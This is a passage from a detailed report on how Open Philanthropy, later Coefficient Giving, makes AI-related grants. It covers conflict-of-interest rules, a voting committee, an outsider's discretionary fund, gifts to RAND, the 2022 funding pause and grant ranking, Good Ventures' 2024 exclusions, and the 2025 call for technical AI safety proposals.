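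Open Philanthropy kept a few disclosures where people had already discussed the relationship publicly, or where a reader needed to know about it to understand the basic case for the grant. The OpenAI disclosure was still online in 2025. Open Philanthropy did not say which of these exceptions applied, though both plausibly did.

Open Philanthropy explained that its views on what was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. The privacy concern is reasonable, since people who apply for a grant have not agreed to have a friendship or past romance listed on the funder's website. Internal disclosure may also provide most of the benefit for an ordinary program officer's grant, because the approver can act on it. But outsiders may be the only people who can freely question a conflict at the top. If Open Philanthropy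 had made the OpenAI grant in the autumn of 2017, it might not have told the public about the relationships.

### How the current policy would apply

The present rules are more formal than the five safeguards. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grant investigators to update their lists of possible conflicts at least once a year. The lists include family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and others who might overlap with the investigator's grants. The legal team reviews each list, consults leadership and recommends what to do about any conflict.

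The mildest remedy is to tell the other approvers about the conflict. The legal team can also require an independent reviewer to evaluate the grant, or require the investigator to withdraw from the investigation. The choice depends on how intense the conflict is, whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available, and how great the risk of actual or apparent bias is. A staff member's performance may be judged less favorably for failing to disclose a potential conflict, but never for disclosing too much.

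If Karnofsky had been the OpenAI grant's investigator under these rules, he would have had to list his fiancée and very probably her brother and Christiano too. The legal team would have reviewed the relationships, and any other approver would have had to know about them before the investigation began. Given the engagement, the shared house and the record size of the grant, a careful lawyer would probably have recommended at least an independent review. Recusal would have been a serious possibility, but the policy does not make it automatic for any relationship, and a lawyer might have decided that nobody else at Open Philanthropy knew enough about AI to take over.

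The board seat would have faced a separate obstacle today, because Coefficient Giving now generally discourages staff from serving on nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees. Its reason is that a director owes loyalty and confidentiality to the organisation. It allows board service under certain conditions, but suggests acting as a board observer or giving detailed feedback instead. As a director, Karnofsky had to serve OpenAI's interests and keep its confidences, while Open Philanthropy needed his candid opinion on whether to renew the grant. An observer would have had fewer such obligations, but also no vote. Open Philanthropy would probably have asked for an exception, since it had based its whole case for the grant on having a real part in governance.

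Other features of the 2017 grant would have met the current rules, which don't require Coefficient Giving to publish a conflict, name the investigator or say who recused themselves. The rules apply to team members, so it is unclear how far they would cover outside advisers such as Amodei and Christiano, who worked for the grantee.

The policy is least clear about approvers. The annual lists apply to people who investigate or recommend grants, and a senior leader who only signs off may not count as either. Under a general rule, everyone is still supposed to bring conflicts to the legal team. In 2025, Open Philanthropy gave examples closer to Karnofsky's situation, including a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee, and one who supervises the investigation of a grant to a friend or romantic partner. The current public summary no longer includes those examples, and it does not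 specify who decides when the chief executive, to whom the legal team may ultimately answer, has the conflict.

This gap matters more since the recent move to a single approver for typical AI grants. In 2017, an approver with a conflict could at least disclose the relationship to the other approver. Now there may be no other approver, so an independent check will depend on the legal team finding someone to do it.

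## Two experiments: a voting committee and a fund run by one outsider

Open Philanthropy has also tried two alternatives to its usual pairing of an investigator with one or two approvers. In March 2018 it gave an outside adviser, Carl Shulman, $5 million to grant as he saw fit. The next year it had a committee vote on how much to give some of its largest grantees.

### How the committee set a grant

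The Committee for Effective Altruism Support was a small group of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers. It dealt with large grantees in the effective altruism community, including groups working on AI risk. Karnofsky (2019), in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, called it an experiment with a new way of setting grant sizes.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members first read material the grantees had submitted, then met to discuss it and how much more money each organisation could use well. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, and could hold some of it back for later. Open Philanthropy averaged these proposals to get the final grants.

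The committee therefore mostly decided how much to give, which Open Philanthropy had previously done in rather improvised ways. For example, it had said that its 2018 grant to 80,000 Hours would be the smallest of several figures, including $1.25 million and the amount 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017. Open Philanthropy mentioned this rule when it recommended $510,000, a grant that Beckstead and Nicole Ross investigated.

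Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for trying a committee. As its grantees grew, it struggled to judge how large each grant should be. It also struggled to understand each grantee's strengths, weaknesses and impact well enough to oversee it, and this oversight mattered more because Open Philanthropy was providing so much of the money. It hoped that involving more people would make its judgements "less idiosyncratic" and create more points of accountability for each organisation.

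It also admitted that individual donors sometimes seemed to think it had investigated these organisations more deeply than it had. This is a problem for the 80,000 Hours rule. If other donors gave because they trusted Open Philanthropy's research, and Open Philanthropy based its own grants partly on their gifts, each was partly relying on work the other had not done.

### Averaging and enthusiasm

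Karnofsky had argued in 2016 that a compromise among many people is unlikely to be extraordinary. Open Philanthropy tried to avoid this problem by keeping the committee small and averaging the votes instead of requiring a majority or a consensus.

Suppose five members vote to give an organisation $4 million, $1 million, $1 million, $1 million and $0.5 million. The average is $1.5 million and the median, or middle vote, is $1 million. A majority vote would probably also settle on $1 million, since four of the five members would oppose anything higher. If everyone had to agree, the most cautious member could limit the grant to $0.5 million. Averaging gives the organisation 50% more than most members wanted because one member thought it was exceptional. If that member had also voted for $1 million, the grant would have been $0.9 million.

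This committee did not require consensus, and no member had a veto. If four members wanted to give $1.5 million and the fifth wanted to give nothing, the grant would fall only to $1.2 million. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes how a smaller fund, which also supports AI safety, combined independent voting with consensus discussion.

Averages also have a practical advantage over medians, because they always add up to the budget. If three members each want to give all of a $3 million budget to a different organisation, the median vote for each organisation is zero, while the average is $1 million.

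However, averaging rewards exaggeration. In the first example, the enthusiast could get the organisation the full $4 million by voting for $16.5 million, if the other members didn't change their votes. A fixed budget limits this tactic, because she can't allocate more than the total and every extra dollar for her favourite leaves her less to give other grantees. But the members had just discussed the grantees, so they could probably guess one another's votes fairly well. Open Philanthropy was presumably relying on them to vote honestly.

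Averaging also works badly for projects that need a minimum amount of money. If one member wants to spend $1 million on a new institute and the other four want to spend nothing, the institute gets $200,000, which may be too little to open. A program officer who could persuade one approver might fund it in full. The committee largely avoided this problem by working with existing organisations, which can usually hire one person more or fewer. But Karnofsky's argument for few decision-makers was about strange new projects with a single champion, and averaging does little to help those.

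### The committee's AI grants

The committee set at least four AI grants, worth $12.4 million in total.

| Grantee | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years |
| Ought | January 2020 | $1,593,333 |
| MIRI | 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Not stated | $450,000 |

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* notes that the first figure includes money added in November 2019. That grant came on top of the three-year grant from 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* describes a group that studied factored cognition, or breaking a hard question into small parts that people or machines can answer separately. According to Open Philanthropy, the Centre for the Governance of AI planned to spend its grant on visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral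 researcher.

The committee also set the size of large grants outside AI. Open Philanthropy recommended $3,457,284 for 80,000 Hours in 2020, nearly seven times the 2018 grant. *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2021)* reports two grants totalling $7.5 million, which Open Philanthropy recommended a year before the committee ended.

MIRI's 2017 grant was worth $1.25 million a year, and its 2020 grant about $3.85 million a year. Open Philanthropy said in 2020 that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, and that the committee's combined judgements had set the figure. This doesn't explain why the annual amount tripled. MIRI had grown, which probably accounts for part of the increase. The committee may also have been more impressed with MIRI than earlier investigators were, or one or two enthusiasts may have pulled up the average. Outsiders can't tell, because Open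 Philanthropy did not publish the votes or the size of the budget.

MIRI (2020) announced the grant as the largest it had ever received. Together with the second half of the 2019 grant, it came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. It had set up the committee partly because it felt unable to oversee organisations that relied so heavily on its funding, and MIRI now relied on that funding slightly more. MIRI's other new grants were far smaller. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on existential risk, gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had expected, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $100,000.

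About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant was due to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had recently agreed to fund grants alongside Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy later abandoned the partnership, and other funders covered his share, so the grant stayed the same size.

The committee may have made each grantee answer to more people, but it left outsiders less to examine. In 2016, Open Philanthropy named the investigator for its MIRI grant and explained the grant's size. Its descriptions of the later grants list the committee as the investigator, and the committee's page doesn't name any members. Outsiders therefore can't compare a member's past judgements with the results, or check whether members had ties to the organisations they were voting on. Some very likely did, since Open Philanthropy described the members as "close-in people".

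### Why the committee ended

Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022 without publishing a reason and replaced it with two teams. One worked on building the community concerned with global catastrophic risks, and the other supported effective altruism projects in global health and wellbeing.

Changes in staffing may explain the decision. Zabel (2022), in *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, wrote that she had taken over this work in early 2019 from Beckstead, who had been doing it part-time. (Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future should be a priority.) By March 2022 her team had four people, and the money it committed had grown from about $17 million in 2019 to about $60 million in 2021. A committee of advisers is most useful when no staff member has time to get to know the grantees well, which was less the case as the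 team grew.

Zabel had also lost some interest in the kind of question the committee answered. She thought the fifth evaluation of a grantee would probably teach her much less than the first, and her team was spending less time on evaluation and more on creating new things to fund. She believed that committed people's time was scarcer than money. A committee takes time from several such people to refine the size of grants that would mostly go ahead anyway, so it fits poorly with these priorities. But Zabel did not mention the committee, and she was describing only her own team.

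To start the second team, Robinson (2022), in *New grantmaking program*, advertised for a program officer who would have at least $10 million to allocate in the first year. The two programmes would operate independently but could fund a grant together if both thought it was strong. Open Philanthropy was thus returning to specialised program staff for grants to effective altruism groups. It did not say who would take over the committee's AI grantees.

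### Carl Shulman's fund

Shulman was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had advised Open Philanthropy extensively. The Centre for Effective Altruism held the $5 million for him. Karnofsky was the grant investigator.

Open Philanthropy wanted to test whether Shulman could do more good with his first $5 million than it could with its last $5 million. Shulman could pass this test even if his best ideas were much worse than Open Philanthropy's best, because a sensible funder pays for its best opportunities first, and its last dollars go to the weakest grants it is still willing to make. Suppose Open Philanthropy's best grants do ten units of good per dollar, its weakest do four, and Shulman's best ideas do six. Moving $5 million from the weakest grants to Shulman would then raise the good that money does from 20 million units to 30 million.

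Many well-informed people might pass this test with a small enough sum, and Open Philanthropy said it might try the same thing with others. The argument gets weaker as the sum grows, because Shulman would also run out of his best ideas. It also assumes he would find grants Open Philanthropy would not have made anyway. Open Philanthropy thought he could. His suggestions had included research on when transformative AI might arrive, such as economic models of what happens when machines take over parts of AI development. He also suggested studying how to predict progress in drug development and how quantum computing might affect chemistry and nanotechnology.

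In July 2019, Griffes asked on an online forum what the fund had done with its money (*What grants has Carl Shulman's discretionary fund made?*, 2019). Sam Deere replied that some investigations were in progress but that the fund had made no grants in its first 16 months. It had, however, backed a donor lottery, in which people pay into a pot and one of them, chosen with probability proportional to their contribution, decides where all of it goes. The backer fills up the pot and takes the remaining chance of winning. On average this costs the backer nothing, but the backer has to be able to absorb swings of around a million dollars.

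Shulman gave a fuller account in March 2021, three years after the fund began. He had made a grant to ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and had paid for research on nuclear war at Rethink Priorities. He had also given small sums to researchers testing two ideas he considered implausible but important if true. One was that creatine, a dietary supplement, improves vegetarians' thinking. Most of the money was still invested. He did not mention any AI grants. When Griffes asked how he planned to report on future grants, Shulman said he had no particular plan.

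The creatine researchers published their results by February 2024, after delays that Shulman blamed partly on the coronavirus pandemic. They thought a small benefit was possible but did not find large effects on the abilities they measured, which is a typical result for a small bet on an unlikely idea.

### Why the fund was slow

Shulman explained that he could usually recommend major grants to other funders, so he used his own fund only when no other route was more appealing. This is a sensible way to manage a small fund, because it saves money for ideas that only he would support. But it makes the fund a poor test of Open Philanthropy's hypothesis. Many of his best ideas presumably went to other funders, which left the fund with unusual cases, often involving what he called special circumstances or restricted funding. Its record probably understates how good he was at finding grants.

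His experience also shows that removing sign-off does not by itself make grantmaking fast. Someone still has to find a project, check it and decide it is good enough. The legal and administrative steps would not have explained such a long wait either. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, which Gertler (2020) reposted on the same forum, gives a median of 13 days between recommendation and payment across 311 grants in 2019.

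An approver can delay a grant but may also put some pressure on the investigator. A program officer who recommended nothing for 16 months would have to explain why to a manager. Open Philanthropy announced no deadline for Shulman, and he had other work.

A funder that gives someone full discretion over money has to accept that the person may decide not to spend it. It is unclear how much good was lost because of Shulman's delay. If there were grants in 2018 that would have done more good than Open Philanthropy's last $5 million, their benefits came late or never. Otherwise, he was right to leave the money invested.

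### Outside investigators with normal approval

At the same time, Open Philanthropy was running an "external investigators" programme with similar aims, in which Shulman also took part. Outsiders in this programme looked for grants too, but their recommendations went through the standard process, and Open Philanthropy's decision-makers discussed the reasoning in detail.

This could have been a useful comparison, since the same person was proposing grants both with and without needing approval. Open Philanthropy has not published a list of the grants that came through external investigators, but Shulman's account suggests that he was often content to persuade another funder. Grants that went through approval could draw on much more than $5 million, and somebody else read the case before the money went out.

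He may have found the approvers unusually easy to persuade, because Open Philanthropy already knew and trusted him. An outsider they didn't know, or whose ideas they found hard to follow, would gain more from an independent fund, but Open Philanthropy would have had less reason to give one to such a person.

Funders can also shorten the approval process without eliminating it. GiveWell ended its small discretionary grants in February 2026 and gave its research subteam leaders more authority to approve grants under $1 million.

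### The RAND gifts

A later series of gifts gave a different outsider discretion over larger sums. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* describes $2.5 million for RAND, an American policy research organisation, to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. He used it for a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research on emerging technology and security that policymakers need. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025, some of which he gave to RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China.

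Other gifts in the series were bigger. Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million in April 2023 to launch the training programme and the research fund. Good Ventures lists $10.5 million in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) and $6 million in *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* (2024). The five gifts totalled $27 million, more than five times the size of Shulman's fund. Open Philanthropy also recommended $14 million for Matheny to spend on biosecurity.

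Matheny had less discretion than Shulman because he was choosing among programmes at RAND, whereas Shulman could look for recipients almost anywhere. The gifts to RAND therefore resemble the unrestricted support that Open Philanthropy often gives to the head of an organisation it trusts. RAND's staff could also carry out Matheny's decisions, so he didn't need to find and investigate a new grantee each time. The descriptions of the gifts do not show how quickly RAND spent the money.

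Open Philanthropy's own staff also took part. Muehlhauser recommended four of the five AI gifts, and Trevor Levin, from the same team, recommended the other. They were judging Matheny and RAND rather than each project. Open Philanthropy cited Matheny's work at IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, at a technology policy centre, and in the White House. The centre was apparently Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose launch had been Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant recommendation of 2018. If so, Open Philanthropy had already seen how Matheny ran a grantee, which is close to the extended trial that Karnofsky considered the only good test of whom to trust.

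Giving Matheny the money in instalments provided a further check, because staff could look at what he had done with one gift before making the next. Shulman received his whole fund at once. The check on Matheny was probably weak at first, since the first two gifts were only six months apart, too short a time to judge a training programme or a body of research. But staff could at least see which projects Matheny had chosen.

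### What an evaluation could use

Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving appears to have published an evaluation of the committee or of Shulman's fund. In 2019 Karnofsky planned an internal team that could assess the organisation's impact with some independence from the staff who made the grants. A year later the team had finished one major case study and was working on several smaller ones, but had nothing it could publish, partly because the studies drew on frank conversations with grantees. Open Philanthropy felt it was gaining clarity mainly about more mature causes with nearer-term results, such as criminal justice and farm animal welfare.

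The committee would be unusually easy to study because each member submitted a separate allocation. If Open Philanthropy kept those allocations, it could check whether grantees that one member rated far higher than the other members did later outperformed those that everyone moderately liked. That would help test Karnofsky's guess that group decisions screen out the best grants. Shulman's fund would be harder to study fairly, because the study would also have to count the ideas he passed to other funders and estimate what those funders would have done without him.

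## The 2022 funding pause and the 2024 donor restrictions

Shulman needed nobody's approval, but he still had only $5 million. Program officers also work within limits, because people above them decide how much money is available and what it can fund. Those limits tightened in 2022, when other funding for AI safety collapsed, and again in 2024, when Good Ventures decided to stop funding certain kinds of work. Both changes reduced program officers' freedom, regardless of their track records.

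### The pause

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its foundation had quickly become a major funder of longtermist work, including AI safety. On 10 November, Karnofsky announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022) that Open Philanthropy was pausing most new commitments in its programmes on AI risk, biosecurity, and the growth of the effective altruism community.

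Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it now had to consider many projects that the FTX Foundation might otherwise have funded. Its own capital had also shrunk over the previous year, partly because Meta's share price had fallen, while its spending and the number of people seeking grants kept growing. Karnofsky concluded that it would have to raise its bar, or standard for funding a grant. The bar was then only general guidance about which requests to fund generously, consider carefully or reject.

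During the pause, staff could still make urgent grants, especially small ones, that seemed very likely to clear a higher bar. Open Philanthropy also kept its existing promises and paid for whatever its core grantees needed to avoid harmful disruption. Its calls for applications stayed open, though it would not evaluate most new applications until the pause ended.

Karnofsky wrote on behalf of the whole organisation and did not say whether Tuna or Moskovitz had asked for the pause. He expected it to last about a month, but it lasted roughly seven weeks, ending around the turn of the year. He announced its end on 30 January 2023.

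Some readers thought Open Philanthropy should be spending more. One argued that it could fund FTX's grantees quickly and with little effort, because they were already at work and people Open Philanthropy trusted had vetted them. Another replied that those people had applied a lower bar because money was plentiful at the time. The reply seems right, since a decision to fund a project can become outdated when the budget changes, even if the investigator was completely reliable about what the project would achieve.

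### Ranking grants against one another

To set the new funding bar, Karnofsky had staff rank nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX-associated funders (Karnofsky, 2023, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*). Each team lead ranked their own team's grants, using rough estimates of impact and the grantmakers' intuitions. Karnofsky then merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leads but adding his own judgement.

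Rankers were told to put one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. Read literally, this instruction favours large grants, since a very good $5 million grant does more than a slightly better $50,000 one. Karnofsky later decided that impact per dollar was the better measure and suspected that most rankers had used it anyway.

Sometimes the rankers split a grant into parts, because the first $1 million a project receives often does more good than the next. Suppose a research group asks for $2 million to test AI systems for deception. The first $1 million would pay for its four best researchers, and the second would pay for four more, whom the group would struggle to supervise. Two other groups want $1 million each, and the budget is $3 million.

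| Rank | Part of a grant | Units of good | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deception group, first $1 million | 10 | $1 million |
| 2 | Second group | 8 | $2 million |
| 3 | Third group | 6 | $3 million |
| 4 | Deception group, second $1 million | 5 | $4 million |

The money runs out after the third row, so the deception group gets half of what it requested. Its investigator favours funding both halves. Even if the approvers agree with all her numbers, they refuse the second half because the third group would do more with the money. With a budget of $4 million, they would have approved everything.

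If the approvers had ranked the $2 million request as a whole, its average of 7.5 units per million would have put it second, and the third group would have received nothing. The total good would have been 23 units instead of 24. But the method depends on honest estimates of how quickly the benefits fall off, and an investigator who wants the full amount has a reason to say the project can't be divided.

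Karnofsky sorted the real list into tiers, with tier 1 the best. He and his colleagues considered what different cut-offs would cost and agreed, with what he called "a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in tier 4 or better. They would fund tier 5 only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate, and they warned that they might later stop funding that tier altogether.

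About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy granted over those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have qualified under the new rules. These are shares of dollars, so they don't show how many grants would have failed. One reader, Haydn Belfield, counted 142 longtermist grants worth about $235 million in roughly the same period. A $38.9 million grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology made up a sixth of that total.

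Program officers kept a good deal of influence after the exercise, since the ranking relied heavily on their teams' judgement. But they could no longer get a grant approved just by showing that it was good. It now had to be at least as good as the weakest grants in tier 4, and Karnofsky expected investigators to know some of those grants well enough to compare.

For the same reason, he could not tell outsiders much about the bar. Several heads of grantee organisations said they would be happy for him to publish their tiers. Others objected that readers would take a grant's tier as a verdict on the whole organisation, and that a list made so quickly might easily be wrong by a tier. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities, who was among those willing, understood that Open Philanthropy did not tell grantees their own tiers.

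### How much to spend each year

The ranking showed which grants to cut first. To decide how many to cut, Karnofsky's team estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its longtermist money had to last 20 to 50 years. They assumed that longtermist work would get 30% to 50% of all Open Philanthropy's funds, compared with about 30% until then.

A fund that earns a return of r a year after inflation can spend a fixed share of its starting capital, r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), at the end of each year for n years. With a 5% return, that share is about 8% for 20 years and 5.5% for 50, the figures Karnofsky used. A $1 billion fund could therefore spend about $80 million a year for 20 years or $55 million a year for 50. Making the fund last two and a half times as long reduces its annual budget by less than a third. Under the new policy, longtermist spending could roughly double before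 it reached the 20-year pace.

Several readers asked why a funder that expected transformative AI fairly soon would plan to have money left in 20 years. Karnofsky answered that extra money might be especially useful just before transformative AI arrived, when it would be clearer what to do. He added that even a 10% to 25% chance of a longer wait was some reason to hold money back. He also said he had looked over the ranked list and did not think the grants below the bar were strong enough to justify faster spending.

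In principle, he would have preferred to estimate the value per dollar of every present and future grant and fund any that beat the worst grant Open Philanthropy would ever make. But he had seen several attempts at this and did not trust the results enough to act on them. When a reader asked whether the weakest grant now had to be two or three times as good as before, he had no good answer, since a ranking can put grants in order without measuring how much better one is than another.

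Ranking outlasted the emergency. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving still listed it among the methods it uses where impact is too hard to calculate.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" and would not, by default, enter new causes in the near term. These sub-causes accounted for less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one programme. Good Ventures said that rapid expansion had stretched its leaders too thin, and that it wanted to concentrate on work they believed in and had time to engage with. It also said that it had made the decision itself, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, and that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

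Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*, apologised to the affected grantees on Open Philanthropy's behalf. He said staff would now face a higher bar for any grant likely to take up much of Good Ventures' limited attention. He also described whole fields' depending so heavily on one funder as a structural risk.

Moskovitz gave more personal reasons in the discussion under Berger's post. Energy, attention and political influence were scarcer for him than money, and each new area used up some of them. He also felt responsible for what grantees did, whoever had picked them. Open Philanthropy had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed the San Francisco district attorney Chesa Boudin. Many people in the city thought Moskovitz supported Boudin and disliked him for it, though he hadn't voted for Boudin.

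Hits-based giving assumes that a funder loses roughly the money spent on a failed grant. Moskovitz complained that he lost a good deal more than that on some grants, including ones that might be successes by Open Philanthropy's standards. He first tried to deal with the problem grant by grant, but his impressions when a grant was made did not reliably predict whether he would regret it. He did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement about this enough either. So he chose broad exclusions, knowing that they would rule out some good work. He objected when readers reduced his reasons to a fear of bad publicity.

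Neither Good Ventures nor Berger published a full list of the excluded areas. Berger's one example was research on whether digital minds, such as future AI systems, could matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore this as a possible new area, so most of the loss would not have been included in the 5% figure, which covered existing giving.

The restrictions also affected Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. Its head, Oliver Habryka, wrote that Open Philanthropy could apparently no longer fund Lightcone, although it worked on AI safety. He called the policy a "blacklist" of certain methods and associations rather than a narrowing of priorities. Moskovitz replied that he could not know every grantee and had needed to make broad decisions.

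### Whose judgement should count

Habryka was confident that most of Open Philanthropy's staff, if asked, would say they could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. In a reply that appears to be his, Berger accepted "non-trivial" but treated whether the change was "huge", as Habryka had called it, as a matter of opinion. Berger also pointed out that staff had never decided alone, because every grant went through review. But he agreed that in this case Good Ventures had not let Open Philanthropy weigh the costs and benefits.

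An approver who rejects a grant has at least read the case for it and might be persuaded by a better one, but when a donor excludes a whole field, the program officer has no reason to write a case at all. Karnofsky had worried that staff would hold back their best ideas to please approvers, and Habryka reported something similar among people who depended on Open Philanthropy's money. Moskovitz accepted Habryka's account of a chilling effect, said he had not intended it, and promised to try to reduce it.

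Tuna and Moskovitz were entitled to set limits because the money is theirs. Open Philanthropy only ever recommended grants, and nobody is obliged to fund work they don't want to answer for. One commenter thought it healthier for projects to get their money from people who wholeheartedly believe in them. But the critics mostly argued that these particular limits would do harm, and the donors' right to set them doesn't answer that.

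Someone suggested that Good Ventures give a lump sum to an independent body and let it choose the grants, similar to a larger, more permanent version of Shulman's fund. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible.

Moskovitz and Good Ventures hoped other donors would fill the gaps, and to some extent they have. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide, lists a Digital Minds Fund at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* also accepts applications about artificial sentience, though its grants rarely exceed $300,000. Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had helped create the shortage of donors by discouraging his projects to bring in more. Moskovitz said he regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of the responsibility.

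Good Ventures partly changed its mind in October 2025. It became willing to fund work on digital minds again and to consider a wider range of proposals on right-of-centre AI policy and big-picture questions about the future.

### Do donors review individual AI grants?

Tuna approved the earliest grants by email. Staff later made many decisions without her, until she and Moskovitz became more involved again around 2024. Today, the investigator's manager and senior leadership at Coefficient Giving decide which grants to recommend. The donors' own foundation, the Good Ventures Foundation, must still formally approve any recommendations it receives, but this is mainly a legal check.

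Good Ventures also decides case by case whether to fund some AI proposals. The October 2025 announcement said that the newly permitted work on AI policy and big-picture questions would be judged this way for the time being. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, reported that Coefficient Giving had evaluated and endorsed it and was recommending it to other donors, but had confirmed with Good Ventures that Forethought did not fit the foundation's preferences. Good Ventures may have studied Forethought's work closely or simply applied a general rule without examining the work. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that the foundation has no staff of its own, so Tuna and Moskovitz would probably have had to do any close study themselves.

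Over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants go ahead, but that figure excludes refusals like this. If staff ask Good Ventures first and it declines, they have no reason to seek conditional approval for a grant from its money.

Coefficient Giving can now take such a proposal to more donors. According to its *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the organisation worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. In November 2025 it turned all its programmes, including AI, into funds that other donors can join. Donors who would rather choose each grant themselves can ask for a custom menu of options, and the program officer then only advises them. Coefficient Giving has not said whether anyone has chosen AI grants this way.

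So far, money from new donors has done little to reduce Good Ventures' influence over AI grants. Outside donors gave more than $300 million in the two years before the change of name, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that most of it went to global health. Moskovitz had hoped that more donors would make Open Philanthropy more independent of him, and he offered to leave its board. Habryka doubted that this would work, because the public would still associate Moskovitz with whatever the organisation funded, and staff would keep his preferences in mind even when spending other donors' money. He thought a large new donor would do better to set up a separate organisation.

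If one donor refuses a grant, a program officer with several donors can take it to another, but she may spend weeks finding one who will fund it. If she uses a pooled fund, she may have to avoid grants that make any of its donors uncomfortable. Berger wrote in his letter for 2025 that he expected working with more donors to tempt Coefficient Giving to become more cautious, and that he thought some of that caution would be appropriate.

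## The 2025 call for technical AI safety proposals and the limits of staff time

Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team had plenty of money but few staff to award it. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited researchers to apply for grants, typically between $50,000 and $5 million. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months, about as much as the team had granted in all of 2024, and could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough.

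### From 300 words to a decision

Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which Open Philanthropy expected to answer within two weeks. It then invited promising applicants to send a full proposal with their research plans, timeline and budget. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would probably be enough for a decision. Staff wanted to discuss their main doubts with applicants for larger grants, and they set a higher bar for new organisations.

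Staff hoped to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. The original version of the page, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), counted the two months from "your application", which may have meant either the first short form or the full proposal. If it meant the short form, the new wording roughly doubled the expected wait, because an applicant might wait two weeks for a reply, spend the recommended six weeks writing the proposal, and then wait two more months for a decision.

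The call closed in April, though staff kept the form open until July for applicants they had asked to revise their first submissions. Other late applicants could also use it, but faced a high bar and slower replies because most of the staff had moved on to later stages. To spread out the work, Open Philanthropy also dropped its July deadline for full proposals. It warned that its bar would rise as staff turned to other projects, so a proposal good enough for funding in May could fail in September. When the bar rose in 2022, the reason was a shortage of money, not staff time.

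Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving appears to have published how many people applied, how many received grants or how long the decisions took. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that its comparable programme for alignment research received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

Suppose Open Philanthropy received 800 short forms, invited 100 full proposals, and split the reviewing among three people. At ten minutes per form, each person would spend about 44 hours on the first stage. At ten hours per proposal, each would spend about 333 hours on the second, or more than eight weeks of full-time work. The reviewers would spend most of their time on full proposals, but they would reject seven in eight applicants after a ten-minute review.

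### Who screens and who approves

Open Philanthropy did not say who read the short forms. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), a job advertisement from that autumn, lists evaluating applications from the call as a possible task at every rank. People at the lowest rank might have only six months of relevant experience. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes placements in which trainees may process incoming proposals for the same team, though this doesn't show that trainees screened the 2025 applications.

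In Coefficient Giving's standard process, open-call applications can go straight to conditional approval, so an approver may first hear of a project when reading the grantmaker's finished case for it. The approver can question that reasoning but hasn't seen the other applicants' forms, and so can't easily tell whether the grantmaker turned down a better project.

Before anyone applied, the team had also narrowed the range of topics to 21 research areas, and it acknowledged that the list was biased towards subjects its evaluators knew. It starred its favourites, such as experiments on whether models only pretend to share their trainers' goals, and set a high bar for three others, including "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligence.

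Even a funder that practises hits-based giving may reasonably steer applicants away from moonshots and towards work it can assess, because a completely new research agenda is hard for a small team to judge quickly. Karnofsky feared that committees would screen out unfamiliar ideas, but a single grantmaker with too little time or the wrong expertise can also do this.

Another grantmaker at Coefficient Giving commented on Mendel's post about the job that, without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and less useful grants for theoretical research and for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, because nobody else there knew those areas as well. The grantmaker thought the team was probably neglecting other areas of similar value. A critic who had spoken with the organisation three times thought that most of its grantmakers lacked a technical understanding of the hardest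 parts of alignment. He doubted that they could easily learn this from the people they talked to, since most of those people wanted money for something specific.

### Money and hours per grantmaker

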